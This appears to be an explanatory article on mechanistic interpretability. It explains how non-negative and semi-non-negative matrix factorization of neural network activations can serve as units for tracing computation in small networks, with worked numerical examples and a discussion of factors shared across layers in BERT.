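# Tracing computation in small neural networks with shared non-negative factors

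## Neurons, attention heads and factors as units of explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network and try to describe the calculation in terms a person can follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with behavioural testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs.

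Researchers have explained the computations of neural networks in terms of single neurons, attention heads and whole layers. Another possible unit is the non-negative factor, a pattern of activity across many neurons that recurs across inputs and whose amount in each input is zero or more. If many inputs or several layers share the same factors, researchers can trace a computation through the network by studying how a factor in one layer produces factors in the next.

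### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a stack of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a matrix of weights learned in training, then passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A hidden activation is any number or vector that the network computes between its input and output. A neuron is one position in such a vector, just after the non-linear function.

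A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU neuron with input vector x, weights w and bias b has the activation

a = max(w·x + b, 0).

It sits at zero until the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and then rises in a straight line.

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is more elaborate. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the network has learned for that token, and every later block adds something to it. Write h_ℓ for the residual stream after layer ℓ. Normalisation steps aside,

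h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})
h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where Attn is a block of attention heads and MLP is a multilayer perceptron, a small network of neurons inside the layer. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and each block can use whatever earlier blocks have added.

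The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies the non-linear function to get the neuron activations a_i, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) leaves out the biases and writes the output as a sum over neurons, Σ a_i v_i, where v_i is the i-th column of the second matrix. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector v_i to the stream, scaled by its activation a_i.

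An attention head moves information between positions. For position i it computes a weight α_ij for each position j that it can draw on, and these weights sum to one. It then adds

Σ_j α_ij W_O W_V h_j

to the stream at position i, where W_V and W_O are learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this formula are separable. The weights α settle which positions the head draws on, and the product W_O W_V settles what it copies from them. Heads in the same layer run side by side, and each adds its output independently of the others.

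Because the blocks add their outputs, we can sometimes expand the whole network into a sum of separate routes. For a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues get one term for the direct route from embedding to output and one term for each head. The direct term depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow it ("Obama" after "Barack"). Anything that depends on earlier context has to go through a head. Adding an MLP makes the expansion less clean, because a non-linear function of a sum is not the sum of the function applied to each term. This is a large part of why tracing computation through neurons is difficult.

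### Why single neurons can be hard to read

A neuron is easy to interpret if it activates strongly on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its value. Many neurons are harder to interpret. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of a neuron that activates on pictures of dice and also on pictures of poets. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An observer can't tell from its activation alone whether the network has detected dice or poets.

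One proposed cause is superposition. A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents, and a common assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. A network in superposition uses more than n directions, so measuring one feature also picks up traces of others. This interference can do little harm if features are rare. Nanda works through an example in which two features point opposite ways along one axis and each is present in 1% of inputs. Sharing the axis is useful about 2% of the time and fails only when both features appear together, about 0.01% of the time. A model may also need to share dimensions because it can have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens but a residual stream of only 768 dimensions.

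Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But a layer with fewer features than neurons could also have polysemantic neurons, because the feature directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Anyone looking for better units than neurons could describe such a layer completely with a modest number of well-chosen directions, but would need more directions than neurons to describe a layer with superposition.

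### Circuits, edges and interventions

Interpretability researchers usually draw a network as a graph. The nodes are units of some chosen kind, and an edge is a number that measures how much one unit affects a later unit, under a stated definition of effect. A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. A circuit is a subset of the units and edges that researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

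The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Given a sequence such as A B C A B, it raises the probability of C. The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position. The later head finds the position whose previous token matches the current one, and raises the probability of the token at that position. Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, which is consistent with the later head depending on the earlier one.

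To check a claim of this sort, researchers intervene. Ablation removes a unit's activity by setting it to zero, to its mean over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Activation patching is the last of these: run the network on one input, replace the unit's activation with the value it had on a different input, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The effect of a set of units S on input x is

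s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the network and M is some score of its output, for instance how much it prefers one answer over another. Suppose the input is "The parents" and the model prefers "are" to "is". If putting in a unit's activation from "The parent" reverses the preference, the unit carries information about grammatical number, at least on that pair. Path patching does the same to a single edge and leaves the unit's other connections alone.

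How stable and task-specific a circuit appears depends on the choice of unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units and once with individual MLP neurons. They took the top-scoring 10% of units on each example and measured what share of them recurred in at least half of the examples. The median share for heads and blocks was 88.6% under one scoring method and 78.4% under another, compared with 3.9% and 4.5% for neurons. The coarse circuits are therefore much more stable, but they are hardly specific to their tasks. Under the first scoring method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit (5.4 under the second). Ablating a neuron circuit damaged its own task far more than other tasks.

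Neurons may still be a useful unit of explanation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, almost perfectly with about 200 MLP neurons. Circuits built with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), trained encoder-decoder pairs that represent an activation by a few active features from a large set, needed about as many units. Earlier comparisons had heavily favoured SAEs. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites one on the small model Pythia-70M in which about 100 SAE features explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the gap to where the neurons were measured. Previous work used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together, and circuits built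 from the neuron activations themselves were about a hundred times smaller. However, each of the 200 neurons might also be active for several unrelated reasons on other text, which would make it hard to interpret.

### Factors, and the four steps of a trace

The proposal that concerns the following sections is to use patterns of neurons as the units. Record a layer's activations on many inputs and arrange them in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per input or token. Then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

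A ≈ DC.

A factor consists of a direction, which is a column of D, and a set of coefficients, which is the matching row of C. The coefficients are non-negative and measure how much of that direction each input contains. The reconstruction error, A − DC, is the part of A that the factors don't capture.

A layer of three neurons might have two factors, one with direction (1, 1, 0) that is active on pictures of dice and one with direction (0, 1, 1) that is active on pictures of poets. An input with coefficients 2 and 1 has the activations 2·(1, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 1). The middle neuron is polysemantic because it is active for both dice and poets, while each factor is active for only one. Because coefficients cannot be negative, a factor cannot be subtracted to cancel part of another, and each can be read as something the input has rather than something it lacks.

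Ordinary non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires both the coefficients and D to be non-negative. ReLU activations are never negative, so NMF applies to them directly, as *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) observed for image networks. Transformer activations often take both signs, so researchers tend to use semi-NMF, which requires only the coefficients to be non-negative.

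It is less clear whether factors get around superposition. Shafran and colleagues used between 100 and 400 factors for MLP layers with thousands of neurons. A factorization with fewer factors than neurons cannot identify more features than neurons. At best, it finds the patterns that matter most on the inputs researchers chose to record.

A list of factors is also not yet an account of a computation. Getting from one to the other takes four steps:

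1. Factorize: split the recorded activations into directions and coefficients.
2. Share: use the same directions or the same coefficients for several layers, so that a factor in one layer has a counterpart in another.
3. Connect: measure how much each factor in one layer contributes to each factor in a later one.
4. Test: intervene on the factors and check that the network's behaviour changes as the proposed path predicts.

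Few studies do all four. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) factorized the game-playing network's activations one layer at a time, over 10,000 inputs, and most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained. *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) and *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tied several layers together through a single shared matrix. Both looked for correlations, such as whether the same cluster of neurons fires for similar images, rather than for causal effects of one layer's factors on another's. Shafran and colleagues did intervene, amplifying a factor to see whether the model's text moved towards the matching concept, but each of their factors belongs to a single layer. The circuit studies connect and test their units fairly thoroughly, but those units are neurons, heads or SAE features.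 A claim that "factors trace the computation" therefore needs checking against what the study did.

### Why the networks are small

Part of the reason is that activation patching takes a separate run of the network for every unit. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, which is manageable, but they have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, and far more possible edges than units. Researchers therefore use gradient-based approximations on large models, but these give different results. The two methods in that study produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by less than a quarter.

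In a small network one can record every activation and try every intervention. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) ablated the connections between components one at a time, measured how far the output diverged, and kept those with a normalised importance above 0.25. It then refined the result by running the model with only the circuit in place. In one very simple circuit it found, the first attention layer pools information across the sequence and the first MLP turns it into a prediction.

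The other advantage of small networks is that researchers sometimes know the right answer. If they generate the training data themselves, they can work out what a good solution must keep track of and compare the factors they find against it. They have no comparable check for a commercial language model. The drawback is that findings from small networks may not carry over to large ones. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers when GPT-3 already had 96. They held that their framework and the induction heads remain at least partly relevant in much larger models, but that researchers were still very far from fully reverse-engineering such models. They also called the absence of MLPs a major weakness of their work.

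### The other meaning of "factor"

Some recent papers on small transformers use "factor" differently, to mean an independent hidden variable in the process that generates the data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emits a symbol, and the five symbols together determine one of 432 tokens. The model receives only the tokens, not the separate symbols.

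To predict well, the model has to track what the tokens so far imply about the state of each process. Each process has a three-dimensional state space. Representing the combined states of all five processes would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas separate representations would need two per process, or 10 in total. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, compared with the 135 that a combined representation would have needed. The processes occupied subspaces at right angles to each other. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) uses "factor" in the same sense for transformers trained on the output of interacting agents, where each factor is a set of beliefs about one agent.

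A factor of this kind is an independent part of the data, and the network represents it in a subspace of two or more dimensions, where coordinates can be positive or negative. Shai and colleagues located these subspaces by linear regression against the known answer, not by non-negative factorization. The two senses of "factor" can also give different counts. For a process that switches among three states, the possible beliefs lie within a triangle, and NMF or semi-NMF could well return one pattern for each corner, giving three non-negative patterns for one independent part of the data. From here on, "factor" alone means the non-negative pattern, and "hidden variable" means the independent part of the data.

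## How non-negative factorization splits activations into parts

The first step of a trace is to factorize the recorded activations, A ≈ DC. For n neurons, m inputs and k factors, A is an n × m matrix, D is n × k and C is k × m. NMF minimizes the squared reconstruction error

‖A − DC‖² = Σ_ij (A_ij − (DC)_ij)²

over all D and C that have no negative entries.

### An example network

The following network is small enough to factorize by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two layers of ReLU neurons:

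h₁ = ReLU(2x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₃ = ReLU(2x₂)
p = ReLU(h₁ + h₃ − 2), q = ReLU(h₂)
output = p + q.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First layer (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Second layer (p, q) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 |

The third input gives 4 rather than 1 + 1 = 2 because neuron p is zero unless h₁ + h₃ exceeds 2, which happens only when both input numbers are present.

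In the first layer, the activations for the third input are the sum of those for the other two, so two factors reproduce the activation matrix exactly. Their directions are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and their coefficients on the three inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These coefficients happen to equal the inputs, so the factorization has recovered the inputs from the first layer's activations.

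### Lee and Seung's updates

Larger matrices need an algorithm. The standard one comes from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000). It fills D and C with random positive numbers and then alternates between two updates:

C_ij ← C_ij · (DᵀA)_ij / (DᵀDC)_ij
D_ij ← D_ij · (ACᵀ)_ij / (DCCᵀ)_ij,

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. All the matrices in these fractions are products of non-negative matrices, so the fractions cannot be negative. Multiplying a non-negative entry by a non-negative fraction leaves it non-negative, and the algorithm never has to correct a sign.

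The updates are a form of gradient descent. The slope of half the squared error with respect to C_ij is (DᵀDC − DᵀA)_ij. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a small fixed multiple of the slope, which can push an entry below zero. Lee and Seung instead give each entry its own step size, C_ij / (DᵀDC)_ij, and the subtraction then simplifies to the multiplication above. The fraction in that multiplication is greater than 1 if raising the coefficient would reduce the error, less than 1 if raising it would increase the error, and 1 if the slope is zero.

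Lee and Seung prove that these steps never increase the error, which isn't obvious because the steps are not small. For a single column c of C, they construct a quadratic function that equals the error at the current c and is at least as large as the error everywhere else. The update moves c to the lowest point of this quadratic. The error there is at most the quadratic's value, which is at most the error before the update. A guide to the proof, *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2025), classifies this as majorization-minimization, a general technique for replacing a hard function with an easier upper bound.

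The bound itself depends on the signs. Lee and Seung replace the error's curvature matrix, DᵀD, with a diagonal matrix whose entries are (DᵀDc)_a / c_a. For a step whose a-th component is c_a u_a, the two curvatures differ by

½ Σ_ab (DᵀD)_ab c_a c_b (u_a − u_b)².

Nothing in this sum can be negative if D and c are non-negative, so the quadratic does lie on or above the error.

For the third input in the example, a = (2, 2, 2), with D fixed at the two correct directions, Dᵀa is (6, 6). If the coefficients start at (2, 2), DᵀDc is (12, 12), so one update halves both and reaches the right answer, (1, 1). If they start at (1, 0), the first becomes 1.2 and the second stays at zero, because each update multiplies the current value. Further updates change nothing, leaving a squared error of 4.8 that raising the second coefficient would reduce.

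Lee and Seung's statement that the updates converge to a locally optimal factorization therefore needs an exception for entries that are zero. Pav (2024), in *An Iterative Algorithm for Regularized Non-negative Matrix Factorizations*, rewrites the rule as an additive update that does not get stuck at zero. Projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then sets any negative entries to zero, also avoids the problem. Code also differs slightly from the theory, because programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. *Co-clustering of Response and Covariate Variables by Tri-Factorizing Their Non-negative Regression Coefficient* (2026), which uses updates of the same kind, limits its guarantees to the rule without that constant.

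Even a run that avoids zeros may stop at a poor answer. The error is convex in C when D is fixed and in D when C is fixed, so in each half of the problem any local minimum is also a global one. The error is not convex in both together, and Lee and Seung consider it unrealistic to expect an algorithm to find the global minimum. Hsu's lecture notes, *Non-negative matrix factorization*, cite a proof that even deciding whether an exact non-negative factorization exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Without the sign constraints, the problem is easy because truncating the matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best possible fit for any k.

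### Additive parts and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) rests on the SVD. It looks for directions at right angles to each other and allows both directions and coefficients to be negative. In the example's first layer it finds the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), up to scale. Leaving out PCA's usual subtraction of the mean, the coefficients of the first direction on the three inputs are 1, 1 and 2, and those of the second are 1, −1 and 0. (Subtracting the mean changes the coefficients but not the directions.)

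This fits exactly too, but it describes the layer differently. The first component is overall activity, and the second is the difference between h₁ and h₃. On the first input, h₃ is zero because one component adds 1 to it and the other subtracts 1. NMF cannot produce a zero by cancellation, so if a neuron is zero on some input and the fit is exact, every factor present in that input must have a zero at that neuron. Each zero in A therefore forces zeros in D or C, and ReLU layers usually contain many zeros. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, a method for explaining image classifiers, likewise expect non-negativity to make both matrices sparse, so that each factor involves few neurons and each input few factors.

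The non-negativity constraint makes the parts additive, but doesn't guarantee that the network uses those parts. If the second layer had contained a neuron ReLU(h₁ − h₃), the network would have computed with the difference between h₁ and h₃, which PCA would have found directly. NMF would still describe the first layer with (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and a reader would have to work out the difference from how the two factors act on the next layer.

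### Encoding new inputs

Once researchers have the directions, they can describe an input that was not in the original matrix. They run the network on it, record its activations a, hold D fixed and solve

minimize ‖a − Dc‖² over c ≥ 0.

Finding the coefficients C with D fixed is a non-negative least squares problem. Every local minimum is a global minimum, and the solution is unique if no column of D is a linear combination of the others. Fel and colleagues learn their directions from image crops, then solve this problem to find the coefficients for whole images. Vogel (2023), in *An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning*, repeats the multiplicative update for C until the coefficients converge. Both methods solve a small optimization problem for each new input, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients in one pass through its encoder.

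In the example network, the input (2, 1) gives first-layer activations (4, 3, 2), which are exactly 2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 2). The input (1, −1) gives (2, 0, 0), which no non-negative combination of the two directions can match. Ordinary least squares gives the coefficients 5/6 and −1/6, while non-negative least squares gives 0.8 and 0. The first coefficient changes because it has to adjust when the second is held at zero. The remaining squared error is 0.8, compared with 4 for the activations' sum of squares. An error like this shows that the new input produces a pattern that was missing from the inputs used in the factorization.

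### Activations with both signs

NMF cannot fit a negative activation, because a product of non-negative matrices has no negative entries. One remedy is semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in D. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced the method.

Semi-NMF can be derived from k-means clustering, which sorts inputs into k groups and represents each input by the average of its group. K-means approximates the data matrix as a product DC, where D holds the group averages and each column of C has a single 1 that marks the input's group. The entries of D can be positive or negative. Semi-NMF lets each column of C contain several non-negative numbers of any size, so an input can belong to several groups in different amounts.

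With C fixed, finding D is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

D = ACᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix to invert is only k by k. Shafran and colleagues, who applied semi-NMF to language models, add a small constant to its diagonal to keep the inversion stable.

The update for C has to handle negative numbers inside its fraction. Ding and colleagues split any matrix M into M⁺ = (|M| + M)/2, which keeps the positive entries, and M⁻ = (|M| − M)/2, which keeps the sizes of the negative ones. The update is then

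C_ij ← C_ij · √( [(DᵀA)⁺ + (DᵀD)⁻C]_ij / [(DᵀA)⁻ + (DᵀD)⁺C]_ij ).

The terms in the numerator push the coefficient up, and those in the denominator push it down. All four terms are non-negative, so C stays non-negative, as before. The square root comes from the upper bound that Ding and colleagues use to prove that the error never rises. When D and A have no negative entries, the multiplier is the square root of Lee and Seung's, so the steps are smaller. The coefficients (2, 2) in the earlier example would move to about (1.41, 1.41) instead of (1, 1).

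Ding and colleagues start the algorithm from a k-means clustering and add 0.2 to every entry of C. Otherwise, the zeros in the clustering would stay zero throughout, as the second coefficient did above. On a small matrix with positive and negative entries, semi-NMF with two factors left a residual of 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for the SVD, so requiring non-negative coefficients barely increased the error in that case.

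The other remedy is to set the negative activations to zero and use ordinary NMF. Ecco, an open-source library for inspecting language models, does this in its *NMF* module. GPT-2 uses the activation function GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU defined as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU is slightly negative for negative z, with a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, and approaches zero as z decreases further.

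Each negative value that clipping removes is small, but there can be many. If 3,000 neurons sit at −0.1, clipping removes a vector of length 0.1·√3000 ≈ 5.5, as long as an activation vector with a single neuron at 5.5 and the rest at zero. Each of those 3,000 neurons was adding a small negative multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. These contributions might largely cancel, or they might point the same way and affect the next layer. Clipping also removes the difference between a neuron at −0.17 and one at almost zero.

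The NMF error does not include the effect of clipping, because it measures the distance from the clipped matrix and not from the original activations. A more informative check is to run the network with the clipped values and see whether its output changes. Many newer language models multiply each activation by a second, gating value, and the product can be a large negative number. Clipping would do much more damage in these models, so semi-NMF is safer.

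### When the factors are unique

In any factorization, doubling a direction and halving its coefficients leaves the product DC unchanged, as does reordering the directions together with their coefficients. A factorization is unique if this kind of rescaling and reordering are the only changes that preserve the fit.

The first layer of the example network has a unique factorization with two factors, but the second layer does not. The second layer's activations are (0, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 2). The directions (1, t) and (0, 1) fit them exactly for any t from 0 to 1, with coefficients (2, 2 − 2t) on the third input. For example, t = 0 gives the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with coefficients (2, 2), and t = 1 gives (1, 1) and (0, 1) with coefficients (2, 0).

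These answers lead to different explanations of the same network. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the third input contains twice as much of the factor in the other two inputs, plus a new factor. Each of these two factors contributes 2 to the output of 4. With (1, 1) and (0, 1), the third input shares no factor with the others, and one factor produces the entire output of 4. The edges from first-layer to second-layer factors would also differ.

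Donoho and Stodden describe the problem geometrically in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003). Each input's activations are a point in space, and the non-negative combinations of k directions fill a cone with k edges. An exact factorization is a cone that contains all the points and stays inside the region where no coordinate is negative. The factorization is unique if only one such cone exists.

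In the first layer, all three points lie in a plane through the origin. The part of that plane with no negative coordinates is a cone with edges along (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Both edges are also data points, so the cone can't shrink without leaving out data or widen without including negative values. In the second layer, the non-negative region runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the data span only the part from (1, 1) to (0, 1). One edge of the cone must therefore be (0, 1), but the other can lie anywhere from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

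The first layer has no such gap because each factor has a pure input, which contains only that factor, and a pure neuron, which is active only for that factor. The pure neurons are h₁ for the first factor and h₃ for the second. The pure inputs stop the cone from shrinking, and the pure neurons stop it from widening. When all k factors have both, the exact factorization into k factors is unique for any k.

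Pure inputs alone do not make the factorization unique. In the second layer, the first and third inputs are pure examples of (0, 1) and (1, 1), yet other pairs of directions fit equally well. Accepting only directions that appear in the data, on the assumption that every factor occurs alone somewhere, makes the solution unique, and efficient algorithms can then find it. A variant that Ding and colleagues call convex-NMF imposes a similar condition by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of recorded activations. Both approaches select (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the second layer because of these added conditions, since the activations alone do not rule out the other pairs.

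Donoho and Stodden prove uniqueness under somewhat different conditions. They consider sets of images made from parts that can each take several positions. Each part in each position must have its own pixel, which corresponds to a pure neuron, and the set must contain every combination of positions. For each part and position, the proof requires enough varied images without that part in that position, but it doesn't require any image to show a part by itself.

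On 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions, Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position. It did not separate the torso, which was the same in every image, and faint copies of the torso appeared in several of the limb factors. A group of neurons that is active on every input could appear in several activation factors in the same way, since nothing in the data determines which factor it belongs to.

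Zeros in the data fix the cone's position. Donoho and Stodden show that if every value is strictly positive and there are as many factors as dimensions, the data can be fitted exactly using either the coordinate axes as directions or the same axes all tilted slightly inwards. In this respect, ReLU activations are better suited to NMF than activations that rarely reach zero.

The choice of inputs can also determine whether a factorization is unique. Adding the input (3, −3) to the example gives (p, q) = (4, 0), which lies exactly along the direction (1, 0) and makes the second layer's factorization unique. However, the same input has first-layer activations (6, 0, 0), which lie outside the original plane, so the first layer would now need three factors. If the network never receives negative numbers in use, it is also debatable whether (3, −3) should determine how we describe its behaviour.

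The problem is worse for semi-NMF. Its directions may be negative, so nothing stops the cone from widening, and even the first layer has infinitely many exact solutions. One solution uses the directions (2, ½, −1) and (−1, ½, 2). Their coefficients on the three inputs are (4/3, 2/3), (2/3, 4/3) and (2, 2), all non-negative, so the first input appears to contain both factors. Researchers who use semi-NMF therefore need additional constraints to determine the factors. At every training step, Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest 1% of entries in each direction, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. This rules out many of the alternatives, but the proof that the error never rises does not cover the extra step.

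### Random restarts

The updates start from random numbers, so a single run gives one of several possible answers. Some runs may stop at a local minimum with a higher error, which is easy to notice. The failure in the example's second layer is harder to notice, because runs from different starting points can all reach nearly zero error but return different values of t.

Researchers should run the factorization many times, discard the runs with high error, and compare the factors in those that remain. Factors can differ trivially in scale and order between runs, so researchers first rescale every direction to the same length and pair up the most similar directions across runs. A factor that appears in nearly every run is a better basis for a trace than one that appears in only a few.

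Ecco runs NMF once, from a random start with a fixed seed (a number that makes the random choices repeatable). Every user therefore gets the same answer, but can't see from one run whether other answers fit as well. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of starting semi-NMF and found similar average scores for how well the factors matched concepts and steered the model's text. Starting from k-means took 1,484 iterations on average, an SVD-based start took 2,474 and a random start took 3,325. The similar scores suggest that the choice of start has little effect on the average quality of the factors, but quite different sets of factors could have the same average.

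Agreement between runs is also limited evidence that the data determine the solution, because an algorithm may tend towards one of many solutions that fit equally well.

### Choosing the number of factors

The best achievable error never rises as k increases, so minimizing the error cannot by itself determine k. In the example's first layer, one factor with direction (1, 1, 1) leaves a squared error of 4 out of a total of 22. Two factors reduce the error to zero, and so do three, but three also allow a useless solution in which D is a copy of A and each input has its own factor. Here k = 2 is the obvious choice because the error stops falling there.

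Activations from trained networks seldom have such a clean cut-off. The error usually falls gradually as k, the number of factors, grows, and an exact fit may need more non-negative factors than PCA components. Researchers often set k by hand or try several values. Ecco uses 10 factors by default, and its documentation suggests that 32 can reveal patterns in a model with more than 18,000 neurons. Shafran and colleagues tested 100 to 400 factors, found similar trends throughout, and left larger values to future work.

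Changing k changes what a factor represents. The single factor (1, 1, 1) measures overall activity in the example's first layer and cannot distinguish the first input from the second. Shafran and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small when they factorized the directions themselves, with a smaller k each time. Factors for particular weekdays merged into factors for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days of the week in general.

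When a factor is hard to understand, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of image crops in which it is strongest and factorize those again, using activations from an earlier layer. This gives finer factors where they are needed without raising k for the whole dataset.

Neither approach identifies a single correct k, and there may not be one if the network represents both the general category and the specific cases. When tracing a computation, it makes sense to repeat the analysis with a few nearby values of k and check whether the proposed path still appears. In small networks trained on artificial data, researchers can also compare k with the number of hidden variables they built into the data, though the two need not match.

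### More factors than neurons

If a layer is in superposition, a factorization needs k to be larger than n. The squared error is little help at that point. The neuron axes alone can already fit any non-negative activations exactly, and if D may have either sign, n + 1 suitable directions can fit any activations at all. Non-negative sparse coding adds a cost for using coefficients:

minimize ½‖A − DC‖² + λ Σ_ij C_ij,

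with C non-negative and every column of D of length 1. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for smaller coefficients, which in practice drives many of them to zero or close to it. The fixed length is necessary because otherwise the algorithm could avoid the cost by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller. D may be non-negative or have either sign. If it is non-negative, Lee and Seung's update for C needs only one change, adding λ to the denominator, which shrinks every coefficient a little at each step. Pav's algorithm supports penalties of this type.

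In the example's second layer, suppose the two neurons have three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The third input's activations, (2, 2), could be 2 units of each of the first two directions, for a total of 4, or about 2.83 units of the last one alone. Sparse coding gives the second description because its total is smaller. This is correct if (1, 1)/√2 is a separate feature and the other two rarely occur together. But sparse coding would give the same description, wrongly, if the input contained both of the other features, because the activations would be identical.

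The penalty also resolves the earlier ambiguity with only two factors. The exact solutions have directions (1, t) and (0, 1). When these are scaled to length 1, the sum of the coefficients is smallest at t = 1, so a small λ leads to a solution close to (1, 1) and (0, 1). Random restarts would then tend to give t ≈ 1, even though every other value of t between 0 and 1 fits the activations equally well.

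## Sharing one set of factors across layers

Factorizing each layer separately returns each layer's factors in an arbitrary order, so the third factor in one layer has no particular connection to the third in the next. Researchers can match similar factors afterwards, or they can factorize the layers together and make them share one of the two matrices.

Let A_ℓ hold the activations of layer ℓ, for ℓ from 1 to L, on the same m inputs. With shared directions, the matrices stand side by side:

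[A₁ A₂ … A_L] ≈ D [C₁ C₂ … C_L].

With shared coefficients, they are stacked on top of each other, and each layer keeps its own directions:

A₁ ≈ D₁C, A₂ ≈ D₂C, …, A_L ≈ D_L C.

In the side-by-side design, each factor is one fixed direction whose amount can differ from layer to layer. In the stacked design, each factor has a single amount for each input and a separate pattern of neurons in every layer. Both designs are ordinary factorizations of a larger matrix, so the algorithms already described still apply.

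### Shared directions need comparable coordinates

Matrices can be joined side by side only if they have the same number of rows, so shared directions require layers of equal width. The rows must also correspond across layers. Two MLP layers may each have 3,072 neurons, but neuron 17 in one does not correspond to neuron 17 in the other. Reordering one layer's neurons, along with their weights, would change the shared factors but not the network's output.

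The residual stream of a transformer is a better candidate for shared factors. Because blocks only add to it, what an early layer writes along some direction stays until a later block changes it. The layers may still differ in scale. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that the average length of residual stream vectors grows with depth in the language models they studied. A squared error summed over all layers would then mostly measure the fit to the later layers. They therefore standardized the activation vectors and divided each error by the variance.

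### Transformer factors in BERT

The best-known use of shared directions is fairly old. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a 12-layer BERT, a language model that uses the text on both sides of each token. They write every activation vector x, from any layer, as

x = Φα + ε, with α ≥ 0.

Here Φ is the matrix D, α is a column of C and ε is the reconstruction error. They call the columns of Φ transformer factors. These columns can have positive or negative entries, so Barez and colleagues describe the method as similar to semi-NMF.

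Yun and colleagues used non-negative sparse coding with a penalty of λ = 0.27. They gave each vector a weight that falls with the square root of its word's frequency, so that common words would not dominate the fit. Training took 200,000 steps of 200 vectors each and about two days on one graphics card.

A factor's importance score measures how much it matters in a given layer, and is the mean of the factor's 1,000 largest coefficients in that layer. Plotted against depth, the scores form fairly smooth curves. Factors whose scores peak in the early layers and then decline slowly usually represent one meaning of a word. Those whose scores peak after layer 6 tend to represent patterns that cover a phrase or more.

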